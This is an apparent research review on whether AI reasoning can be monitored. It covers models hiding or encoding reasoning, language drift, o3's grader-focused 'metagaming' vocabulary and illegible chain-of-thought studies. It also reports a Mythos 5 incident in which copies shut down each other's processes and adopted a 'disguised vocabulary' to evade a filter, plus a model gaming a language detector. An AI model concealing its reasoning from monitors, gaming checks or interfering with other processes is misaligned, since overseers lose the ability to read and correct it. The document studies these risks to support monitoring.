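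Models that gain control over the wording of their reasoning can reason less well. After the training, one model put the word "meow" between the other words of its reasoning, which the original model had only considered doing, but it no longer reasoned coherently about the problem. This is a single example, and the training had mixed effects on accuracy overall, but it resembles the failures in steganographic reasoning, where models could write in the required form or do the reasoning, but not both.

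Scores rose across three OpenAI models, from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. The increase was not steady, however. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-5.5 Thinking had very little control over moderately long chains of thought, while GPT-6 Astra controlled most of them.

Such a large increase removes much of the reassurance that the March result offered, but as far as OpenAI can tell, Astra cannot yet reason steganographically. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes a test in which the model had to solve an unrelated mathematics problem without a monitor noticing. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected the working. That monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, so the test is better evidence that Astra cannot hide its reasoning reliably than that it cannot do so occasionally.

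### Training that changes control and removes the need to write

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measures how each stage of development affects a model's control over its chain of thought and its ability to solve problems without one, both of which could weaken monitorability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning that the model never writes down.

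The finding about reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March result. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out the conflict and adds that Astra's control increased during training. Both findings may be correct, because the effect probably depends on what the training rewards. Training only on mathematics does not reward a model for continuing to follow instructions about style, while commercial models are trained on a much wider range of tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian's experiment, which trained models on edited versions of their own reasoning, makes the effect of model-generated data easier to understand.

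OpenAI measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log2 p_i)

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If every p_i is 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Its uncertainty is 2 bits per token.

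Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing out the steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the anonymous forum writer draganover (2026), gives further evidence of a strong correlation. A likely reason is that human text often gives a result without the working. To predict "57" in a sentence about the cost of varnishing the café's chairs, a model has to calculate the cost before it writes the number. Training a model to predict such sentences better therefore also trains it to calculate without showing the working.

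If this explanation is right, developers cannot easily avoid the effect, because better prediction is the whole aim of pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. He published OpenAI's perplexity figures and proposed perplexity as a basis for safety standards that several companies could share.

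Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the figures as showing that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The large drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 therefore covers the period when OpenAI's models became noticeably better at working without written reasoning. The drop does not explain the earlier rise in control, from 2.6% to 15.4% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. This fits OpenAI's view that control depends more on later training.

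Perplexity is an imperfect guide. It measures only pretraining, and scores from different model families are hard to compare because companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz notes that a change of tokenizer, the program that divides the text, may also have affected OpenAI's series. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

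OpenAI also calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute has reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

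These trends could affect encoded reasoning in opposite ways. A code is less useful to a model that can reason well without writing out its steps. But if the single-pass hypothesis is correct, stronger unwritten reasoning would also let a model calculate, encode and write ordinary prose at once, which the models in these tests mostly could not do. Schulz and colleagues could not afford large reinforcement learning runs on frontier models, and they ask the safety teams at the leading companies to try them.

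## Reasoning that switches between human languages

Models sometimes switch languages while reasoning without being told to. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, switched between English and Chinese after training that put no constraint on its wording. Most of the evidence suggests that models move towards the human languages in which they reason best, although the switching can look like the beginning of a private language to someone who reads only one of the languages.

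### How DeepSeek rewarded a single language

For R1, DeepSeek added a language reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Not counting numerals, the German and English version of the café calculation has 14 words, seven of them English, so it would score 0.5 with English as the target. The plain English version would score 1, but so would the version in which "lantern" means multiplication, because all of its words are English.

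DeepSeek also removed mixed-language chains from the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples it used in a later round of supervised training. How readable R1 became as a result is still disputed.

To measure the effect of the language reward, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward made little difference to the model's mathematics and slightly worsened its coding. DeepSeek accepted the slightly worse performance because people prefer text they can read.

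This loss was small and appeared only in coding, though later papers often cite it as a sign that mixing helps models reason. Comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't settle whether mixing helps either. R1 scored higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (79.8% against 77.9%) and lower on a set of hard science questions (71.5% against 75.8%), and the two models' training also differed in several other ways.

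### What happens when a model cannot switch

A more direct test is to stop a finished model from switching. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) prevented QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, from writing English words while it worked on mathematics problems written in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, but rose on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues suggest that the model was stronger in Chinese on the examination questions but, when allowed, switched to English anyway, a habit that usually helps.

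They also acknowledge that blocking words may reduce performance, because it can force a model to write words it assigns a low probability. Their second experiment partly avoids this problem. They trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether switching languages would help, then blocked or forced switches accordingly. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the examination questions, but the gains varied a lot between test splits.

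The benefit may come from using a stronger language rather than mixing two. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, restricted three models to particular scripts as they solved logic puzzles. For puzzles in Hindi, reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning, and reasoning in Hindi's own script gave the worst results. For puzzles in English, French and Chinese, the models did about as well in the puzzle's own script as without restrictions. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one.

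Mixing languages can still help when translation would lose something. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes models that learned to reason in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They outperformed versions that reasoned only in English or only in Korean. The English-only versions tended to mistranslate the question and drift away from it, while the Korean-only versions reasoned less well overall.

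### Training a model to stay in one language

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, compared several rewards on Qwen3-8B-Base. The model answered mathematics questions in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. One version earned reward only for correct answers, and a second also earned a small bonus when its response was in the question's language. A third started by mixing English with the question's language, and the researchers gradually raised the share of reasoning steps that had to be in the question's language. The table gives averages over the five languages. Consistency is the share of reasoning steps in the question's language, excluding steps that contain only mathematics.

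| Reward | Harder test: accuracy | Harder test: consistency | Easier test: accuracy | Easier test: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 40.0% | 7.3% | 81.2% | 20.7% |
| With a language bonus | 31.8% | 98.2% | 77.2% | 98.2% |
| With a gradually rising target | 38.3% | 97.6% | 79.0% | 98.5% |

The bonus lowered accuracy by 8 points on the harder test and 4 on the easier one. The gradual method recovered most of the loss on the harder test, so much of the loss evidently came from how the researchers applied the pressure. *DeepSeek-R1* reported a smaller drop, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which accuracy did not drop. In that experiment, training for accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and a language reward then restored it.

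Another method in the comparison, M-Thinker, produced a model that learned to satisfy a readability reward without becoming readable. A program judged the language of each response as a whole, and a stronger model rewarded reasoning that matched the English version. The trained model filled its Thai text with English and Chinese words, keeping just enough Thai to pass the language check. On the harder test, 38.2% of its responses were both correct and at least 80% in the right language. Raising the language requirement to 95% reduced that figure to 22.9%, while the gradual method's result fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%. The model had exploited a weak detector, but a person could still see that the text was not proper Thai.

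### Why models switch

The languages in a model's training data account for much of the pattern, which is also how DeepSeek explained the mixing in R1-Zero. Wang, Lange and colleagues found the most mixing when a question was in neither English nor Chinese, and the models usually returned to the question's language for the answer. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) covers 17 models and 23 languages. English dominated the reasoning for most questions in other languages, but Chinese often dominated it for questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai, none of which is related to Chinese.

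Signs of the same preference appear inside the network. Wang, Lange and colleagues converted the internal state at each layer into the word it made most likely. When one model worked on Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated most of the layers and Hindi script appeared only in the last few. Across puzzle difficulties, the use of each script in the layers correlated with its use in the written reasoning, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.996. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because there were only seven levels of difficulty.

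Training data alone cannot explain why switching changes so much between stages of training. Li and colleagues measured it on Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems:

| Model | Main training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
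| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, with a language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Training on human examples and preferences seems to suppress language switching, and rewarding correct answers seems to bring it back. Li and colleagues followed a separate model through reinforcement learning and found that mixing increased steadily. Mixed responses earned higher rewards than single-language responses to the same questions, so training reinforced them. The comparison in the table is less conclusive because the models differ in more than one stage of training.

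Rewards for correct answers seem to draw models towards a language with abundant training data. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on 77.4% of problems posed in Chinese but only 0.6% of those posed in English. In *LANG* (2026), removing the language reward made reasoning in other languages drift into English. This pattern fits the advantage that Guo and colleagues found for familiar ciphers.

#### Efficiency

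Li and colleagues also found switches that made the text shorter or more precise. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero. The English word is a single token, while two Chinese equivalents each take two tokens and are more ambiguous.

However, switching shortens the text very little. The model switches about seven times per problem, so it goes into the other language and back three or four times in a text of about 1,600 tokens. If each of these passages saved one token, the text would be only about 0.2% shorter. Saving tokens might explain why the model chooses a particular word, but it hardly explains why the model habitually switches, unless the more precise words also make the answers more accurate.

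#### Sampling noise

Some switches may happen by chance when a model samples its words. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Suppose an English word has a probability of 95% and its Chinese equivalent has 5%. At a temperature of 1, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, the model would write the Chinese word one time in 20. At 0.6, which DeepSeek used for tests, the rate would be about 0.7%. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the model would never write the Chinese word.

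Li and colleagues used greedy decoding and suggest that this is why R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, contrary to DeepSeek's description. The comparison also depends on the measure, since R1-Zero wrote about twice as large a share of its tokens in another language as R1 did. Random sampling cannot explain why QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on most Chinese problems, because greedy decoding involves no random choices.

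#### Degraded reasoning

Switching can also be a sign that a model is struggling. Wang, Lange and colleagues found that mixing generally increased as puzzles became harder. Li and colleagues describe cases in which QwQ-32B-Preview got stuck, switched entirely to the other language and often still failed. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), four small reasoning models gave their final answers in the wrong language more often as tasks became harder, while the models without reasoning training remained fairly stable. Letting the models reason in any language did not reliably solve the problem.

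Lin and Jurgens controlled for question difficulty and still found that irregular bursts of switching were associated with wrong answers. This makes it less likely that hard questions cause both the switching and the wrong answers, although the bursts could be a result of failing reasoning rather than its cause.

### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

The foreign words in the reasoning of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex are harder to explain, because the rest of the reasoning is in English. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script in tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage. The figure was 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2 called Robin Alpha.

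The words were often coherent substitutes for English ones, and they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. Degraded reasoning therefore explains some of the increase, but the card does not give the share of foreign words that occurred in loops. It also does not name the languages. A count of non-Latin script misses languages such as Spanish and German.

Foreign words in English reasoning more likely come from mild language drift, in which harmless foreign synonyms persist because nothing in training removes them. A pull towards the strongest language would not produce them. The script figures do not cover the odd uses of English words that researchers have also found in OpenAI's models.

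### When a foreign word would be private

A reader can look up a foreign word because its meaning exists independently of the model, but no dictionary covers a word that acquired its meaning during one model's training. Text that mixes languages may still be harder for an automated monitor to read. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) found that models answering questions in mixed languages did about 11% worse on average, and that the mixing introduced unsupported claims and illogical leaps into their reasoning. Translating the text into one language before monitoring it might avoid some of this loss.

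To find out whether a foreign word had taken on a private meaning, a researcher could translate it literally and check whether the reasoning still made sense. Suppose a model wrote "24 chairs, fünf broken, 17 left". "Fünf" means five, so the translated arithmetic would be wrong. One such line could be an ordinary mistake, but a private meaning would be much more likely if the model wrote "fünf" for seven in many problems and kept getting the right answers.

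The researcher would next change the word and let the model continue. If "fünf" meant seven to the model, replacing it with "seven" should leave the later steps intact, while replacing it with "five" should disrupt them. The researcher would also need to replace other words with harmless synonyms, because any unfamiliar change might affect the model.

If a language switch changes a model's answer, that alone doesn't show that the switch carries a hidden meaning. Li and colleagues blocked or forced individual switches and found that some changed whether the model got the right answer. In one helpful switch, the model wrote the English word "notation" instead of a Chinese word meaning "expression". The English word referred more clearly to a notation the model had introduced earlier, so its ordinary meaning explains the benefit.

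The existing studies were not designed to find private meanings. Wang, Lange and colleagues identified the language of whole lines, which would miss most single-word substitutions. Lin and Jurgens did have a language model rate whether the words in mixed reasoning were semantically appropriate. They found that models could switch languages fluently while using the wrong words, especially on Burmese questions. Less accurate wording went with worse results, as one would expect if those words were mostly mistakes. If they had been part of a useful private vocabulary, the models should often have reached the right answer anyway.

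The language a model reasons in can also convey information that its individual words do not. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model trained to follow two patterns of behaviour, one linked to reasoning in English and the other to reasoning in Chinese. After reinforcement learning on one of two sets of questions, the model reasoned in Chinese more often on both sets, although the reward never depended directly on language. A monitor that read only an English translation would understand every sentence but could not use the choice of language to tell which behaviour the model was following.

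## Odd vocabulary in the reasoning of deployed models

Most of the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning keep their dictionary meanings, whereas o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, overuses ordinary English words in senses not found in dictionaries. One passage of o3's reasoning reads "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Researchers know roughly when this vocabulary appeared during o3's training, but they disagree about what caused it and whether other models have anything similar.

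### Word frequencies in o3

In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested o3 for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They also looked for words that the model used unusually often, by comparing its reasoning with web text from 2017:

overuse(w) = frequency of w in the reasoning / frequency of w in web text

"Disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" were extreme outliers. On one set of questions, "overshadow" appeared about 60,000 times as often in the reasoning as on the web. At that ratio, a word that appears once in 10 million words on the web would appear six times in every 1,000 words of reasoning.

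Web pages are not an ideal comparison, because any model's reasoning will differ from them in vocabulary. But o3 used the odd words even more often when answering GPQA, a set of hard science questions, than in tests about deception, so they were not confined to those tests. The pseudonymous forum writer 1a3orn had suspected that OpenAI's published examples were about the strangest in a thousand, but withdrew that estimate after seeing these figures.

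Some of o3's successors also use odd words in their reasoning. METR has published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that contain "illusions" and another frequent word, "marinade". Two chains of thought from GPT-5.2, printed in OpenAI's study of how well models control their reasoning, contain none of these words, but two examples are weak evidence of a change.

A word's high frequency doesn't show that it has a private meaning. A model could write "illusions" constantly because the word stands for something specific, or because training reinforced a meaningless habit. Searching for unusually frequent words also misses common words that take on new meanings without becoming much more frequent.

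### New senses first, loops later

In a March 2026 study for OpenAI, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for such words in versions of o3 from a long stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They were studying metagaming, which is reasoning about grading and oversight that lie outside the task's story. For example, a model playing a plant operator might reason about how a grader will score its log entries.

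Early in training, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". It later used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking its work. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. On one test it wrote "Redwood" about once every 2,900 tokens. METR noticed the same habit in GPT-5.

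Some of this change could be because the model was thinking more about graders and so referred to them more often. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. "Watchers" is also a fairly natural word for people who watch, unlike the translation model's use of "punk" for "child". The drift is therefore mild, but it could still get past a monitor that looks for words like "grader" and "oversight". OpenAI found the new terms hard to identify and needed extensive manual review to find them.

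The odd words were already present at this stage, before safety training, and the grammar had also drifted. In the published samples, the model writes "Myself want to pass" and "They can inspect vantage of conversation", and one sample contains "illusions". The study's forum announcement, *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, includes a line beginning "But overshadow parted illusions", which appears to come from the same stage.

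Safety training seems to have added the repetition. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method the company used for its o-series models, which teaches a model the text of written safety rules and trains it to reason about them explicitly before it answers. According to Schoen, this method includes supervised learning on the reasoning itself, and the endless loops in the released o3 appeared almost entirely after this training, which he had not expected. The March study doesn't measure loops, so the evidence is his comparison of samples from before and after the training.

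The loops are probably not a code. In one case, an OpenAI model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on, and the later copies could have added almost no information. The repetition may have given the model extra positions at which to compute, as filler tokens do. If Schoen is right, pressure on the reasoning text made o3's reasoning harder to read without giving the model a private language.

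Safety training also changed how often o3 wrote about being graded, and by very different amounts from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify a plant's logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Coding task that cannot be completed | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Reason to underperform on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% |

On the log test, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model had stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them. In released products, reviewers manually confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. These figures are minimums because the reviewers saw only what a monitor had flagged.

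### Illegible text in fourteen models

If outcome-based training generally makes models' reasoning hard to read, the problem should appear in other companies' models too. Arun Jose's study of 14 models, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), appeared to find this. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often drifted into nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models were more legible. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way, and harder questions produced more illegible text.

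For the R1 results, Jose made 100 GPQA questions harder by removing the multiple-choice options. The model answered each question three times, and GPT-4o rated how illegible the reasoning was, with higher scores meaning less legible text. The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for smaller models trained to imitate R1.

Jose also tested whether the illegible text contributed to the model's answers. He cut chains of thought off where their legibility dropped below a threshold and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the model had been using the illegible text.

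However, the cut removes the strange words and every later step, including any readable ones, which leaves the model fewer positions at which to compute. A useful control would be to cut readable chains at the same point and measure how far accuracy falls. Jose left several explanations open, including steganography, leftover tokens with no function, and accidents of training.

### The rerun

Anyone can download R1's weights, so many companies run the model and sell access to it. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to these companies, and one called Targon handled the R1 requests. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a great deal, thought the published examples looked like the output of a badly configured server. Such servers can make a model lapse into what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", an almost random mixture of words and fragments.

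In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita. An initial run had also used Microsoft's Azure, but Azure's responses often ran out of space before reaching an answer.

| R1 on the same 100 questions | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more for illegibility | 20.3% | 0% |
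| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response from Novita scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were merely convoluted. Jose had noticed that some hosts returned readable reasoning, but had discounted them because they were labelled as running a quantized R1, with weights rounded to save memory. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita used the same 8-bit rounding, so rounding does not explain the difference.

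A damaged model should do worse, so accuracy helps show which host was at fault. With about 300 answers from each host, the small rise in correct answers from Targon to Novita could be chance. The drop in wrong answers, from 40.3% to 28.8%, is much less likely to be. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. This gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the comparison selects the questions on which Targon had its worst runs. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 itself, so there is no official version to check against.

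Jose replied that he found the rerun convincing. He accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have tested each host's accuracy instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He also mentioned a smaller problem, that the grader had sometimes given high illegibility scores to text that was readable but hard to follow.

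The evidence no longer supports the claim that R1 often reasons illegibly. Comparisons between models, including the link between size and illegibility, are also in doubt wherever hosting might have affected them. Jose thinks the results for Alibaba's models depend less on the host, but he is not confident. Nobody has published a comparable rerun of R1-Zero.

He still defends the finding that models get some use from illegible text. In another experiment, he sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between legibility and accuracy. More legible reasoning was associated with better answers on some questions and worse answers on others. If illegible text were just damaged reasoning, accuracy should have fallen more consistently as legibility fell.

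The two writers disagree less than they seem to. When nostalgebraist said that illegible text did not help R1, the claim was that it did not help more than readable text would have. Jose argues that a model might benefit from text that a monitor can't read, even if plain English would have helped it more. That is possible, but the 53% figure is weak evidence for it without a control.

### Whether drift is the normal result

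Schoen argues that reinforcement learning on outcomes changes what a model's words mean unless the developer acts to prevent it. He doesn't expect a wholly new language or endless loops, and thinks easy remedies probably exist. His main evidence is o3 before safety training. He also points to R1-Zero, whose reasoning DeepSeek had to clean up to produce R1, and to the OpenAI experiment in which mathematics solutions became unintelligible when training rewarded only correctness. He sees unusually clean English in a model's reasoning as a reason to ask whether the developer has been training on that text.

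According to nostalgebraist, o3 is an exception. Many later models are more capable, and some have probably had more reinforcement learning, but the reasoning nostalgebraist has read from models by Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other companies is much closer to ordinary English. Even R1-Zero was easier to read than o3, although DeepSeek did little to make it legible. If o3's style were the default, more developers should have arrived at it by accident. On this view, readability depends on the details of training and the model's initial reasoning style, and very little on the pressure to solve problems.

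1a3orn's favored explanation is midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers train the model on chosen material, often including an earlier model's reasoning. If OpenAI midtrained GPT-5 on reasoning from o3, then GPT-5 inherited its odd words from o3, and they are not a second example of drift. 1a3orn expects OpenAI to drop the style because it brings no benefit, and considers "watchers" to be jargon, far from a new language.

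Schoen replies that nobody in the debate claims a new language appears from nothing. He also says the changes in o3 go beyond giving familiar words slightly more formal meanings.

The strongest objection to Schoen's position is that it seems compatible with any evidence. Illegible reasoning supports the theory, and if the reasoning is legible, the developer may have used countermeasures that outsiders cannot see. nostalgebraist asked what observation the theory rules out, and pointed out that the only countermeasure known to have affected o3's reasoning made it less readable. Schoen answered that this mixes up different kinds of training pressure. Supervised examples of reasoning about safety rules produced the loops, whereas rewards for pleasant-looking reasoning are known to make models obscure their reasoning. He also asked what evidence would change the sceptics' minds.

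The two sides disagree partly because they are looking for different things. The sceptics have read hundreds of chains of thought and report that almost nothing looks as strange as o3. But finding the new senses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" in o3 took extensive manual review, so casual reading of other models would probably miss similar changes. o3 is also a single case, so its visible strangeness is weak evidence of how often such drift occurs. Nobody has yet published the same stage-by-stage count of word senses for another company's model.

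### What Anthropic has disclosed

For a time, Claude seemed to offer a test of these theories. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that, as before, it had not trained on the model's chain of thought. The model nonetheless reasoned in readable English. nostalgebraist took this as evidence that a good starting style can last, since Anthropic had prepared these models with reasoning from earlier models whose reasoning it had supervised directly.

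Claude is a poorer test than it first appeared, because Anthropic later disclosed two exceptions to its rule against training on the chain of thought. According to its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had used tools that could see the reasoning to filter some of the supervised training data, which came from earlier models' transcripts. The second exception was the error, described earlier, that exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.

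Redwood Research describes two further cases. Anthropic exposed Opus 4's reasoning to its training signal because the company had not settled whether avoiding this was a priority. A separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance of missing all of them is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error.

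The problem continued in later models. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic reported leakage in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%. Mowshowitz covers the disclosure in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) under a heading that describes the reasoning as exposed to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

These percentages are upper bounds on how often the reasoning affected the reward. Code that checks whether a program runs, for example, might not use the reasoning at all. But in some cases Anthropic's error exposed the reasoning to preference models, which score text by how highly people are likely to rate it and could easily give tidy English higher scores. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning.

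Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that the accidents matter less than spillover from training on Claude's answers, because Claude sometimes reasons in its answers. He expects the spillover to mainly affect what Claude writes when it doesn't need to write anything, rather than its ability to reason unseen.

Claude's readable English might come from a good starting style, filtered examples, leaked rewards or spillover. Other developers disclose less, and the same explanations could apply to most of the readable models on nostalgebraist's list. A developer could tell these explanations apart by training copies of one model on outcomes alone, with the reasoning hidden from the whole training process. Some copies would start from clean examples of reasoning and others from none, and the developer would track what the words in their reasoning mean at each stage. On Schoen's view, the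 words would change meaning in both groups, while on nostalgebraist's and 1a3orn's, the result would depend heavily on the starting examples.

### Illegible passages in Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 reported clearly more illegible thinking in Mythos 5 than in Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, based on an automated audit of about 2,900 test sessions per model. The reasoning was typically dense, telegraphic and full of jargon, and on rare occasions almost completely illegible.

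Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from training. In a few environments, long stretches of reasoning filled with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. The model usually returned to a more normal style just before it used a tool or replied to a person. In the worst case, a card puzzle, most episodes with long reasoning near the end of training began in ordinary language and gradually became incomprehensible.

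The published sample is a jumble of card symbols, arrows and abbreviations joined by hyphens. The cards keep their standard symbols, so someone who knew the puzzle could follow parts of it. Some of the notation saves space, as the theory of efficient shorthand would predict. But efficiency can explain only part of the style, because the sample also contains rows of skull emojis, the German curse "verdammt" and a long written scream, none of which shortens the text.

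This is the best evidence so far that o3 is not a lone exception. Mythos 5 comes from a different company, and its reasoning became harder to read even though some of it had leaked into the reward, which might have been expected to favour clearer text. But the effect was concentrated in a few environments, which fits nostalgebraist's view that training details matter a great deal. Anthropic has not shown that the invented terms kept stable meanings or tested whether the model needed them to solve the puzzle.

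Anthropic's internal monitoring also found one incident of deliberate evasion. Several copies of Mythos 5 were solving mathematics problems in a workspace they had been given to share by accident, and they began to shut down one another's processes. Some copies wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". They announced this plan openly in their reasoning, but they chose to change their words without being instructed to, because they believed that something was penalising them.

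Illegible text did not make Mythos 5 better at concealment overall. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must carry out a secret side task, it was generally worse than Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. Of the models Anthropic has tested, Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, is among the best at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

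## What paraphrasing removes and what gets through it

A paraphraser may scramble any code that depends on exact wording, so developers can act against a hidden code without finding it first. For this to work, the model that wrote the text must continue from the paraphrase. If only the monitor receives the paraphrase, the model can keep using the code in the original text.

### The paraphraser as a channel

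Call the hidden information, or payload, M. The model writes a text T that carries M, and the paraphraser turns T into a paraphrase P. If the paraphraser has no other source of information about M, a basic result called the data-processing inequality applies:

I(M; P) ≤ I(M; T)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The inequality means that rewording can lose hidden information but cannot add any.

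The paraphraser's capacity, C, sets a second limit. C is the most information about any text that could survive the rewording on average, under the best possible code. Together, the two limits give:

I(M; P) ≤ min(I(M; T), C)

A model with 4,000 bits to hide therefore gets no more than C bits through, however it encodes them.

The condition about other sources matters in practice because a paraphraser that could see the café question might work out the 57 euros itself and add the number to a text that never contained it.

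The text described earlier, with 2,000 sentences and four equally likely wordings for each, could hide 4,000 bits. A paraphraser that picked every wording afresh at random would remove them all. If it instead left each sentence alone 30% of the time and otherwise picked at random, the original wording would appear 47.5% of the time and each alternative 17.5%. The capacity would then be about 0.17 bits per sentence, or 340 bits for the whole text. That is less than a tenth of the original capacity, even though nearly a third of the sentences are untouched, because the reader cannot tell which sentences have changed. To use what remains, a model would have to spread its message thinly over many sentences.

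These figures cover only the choice of wording. A paraphraser that preserves the apparent meaning exactly also preserves any signal in that meaning.

### Three bits per kilobyte

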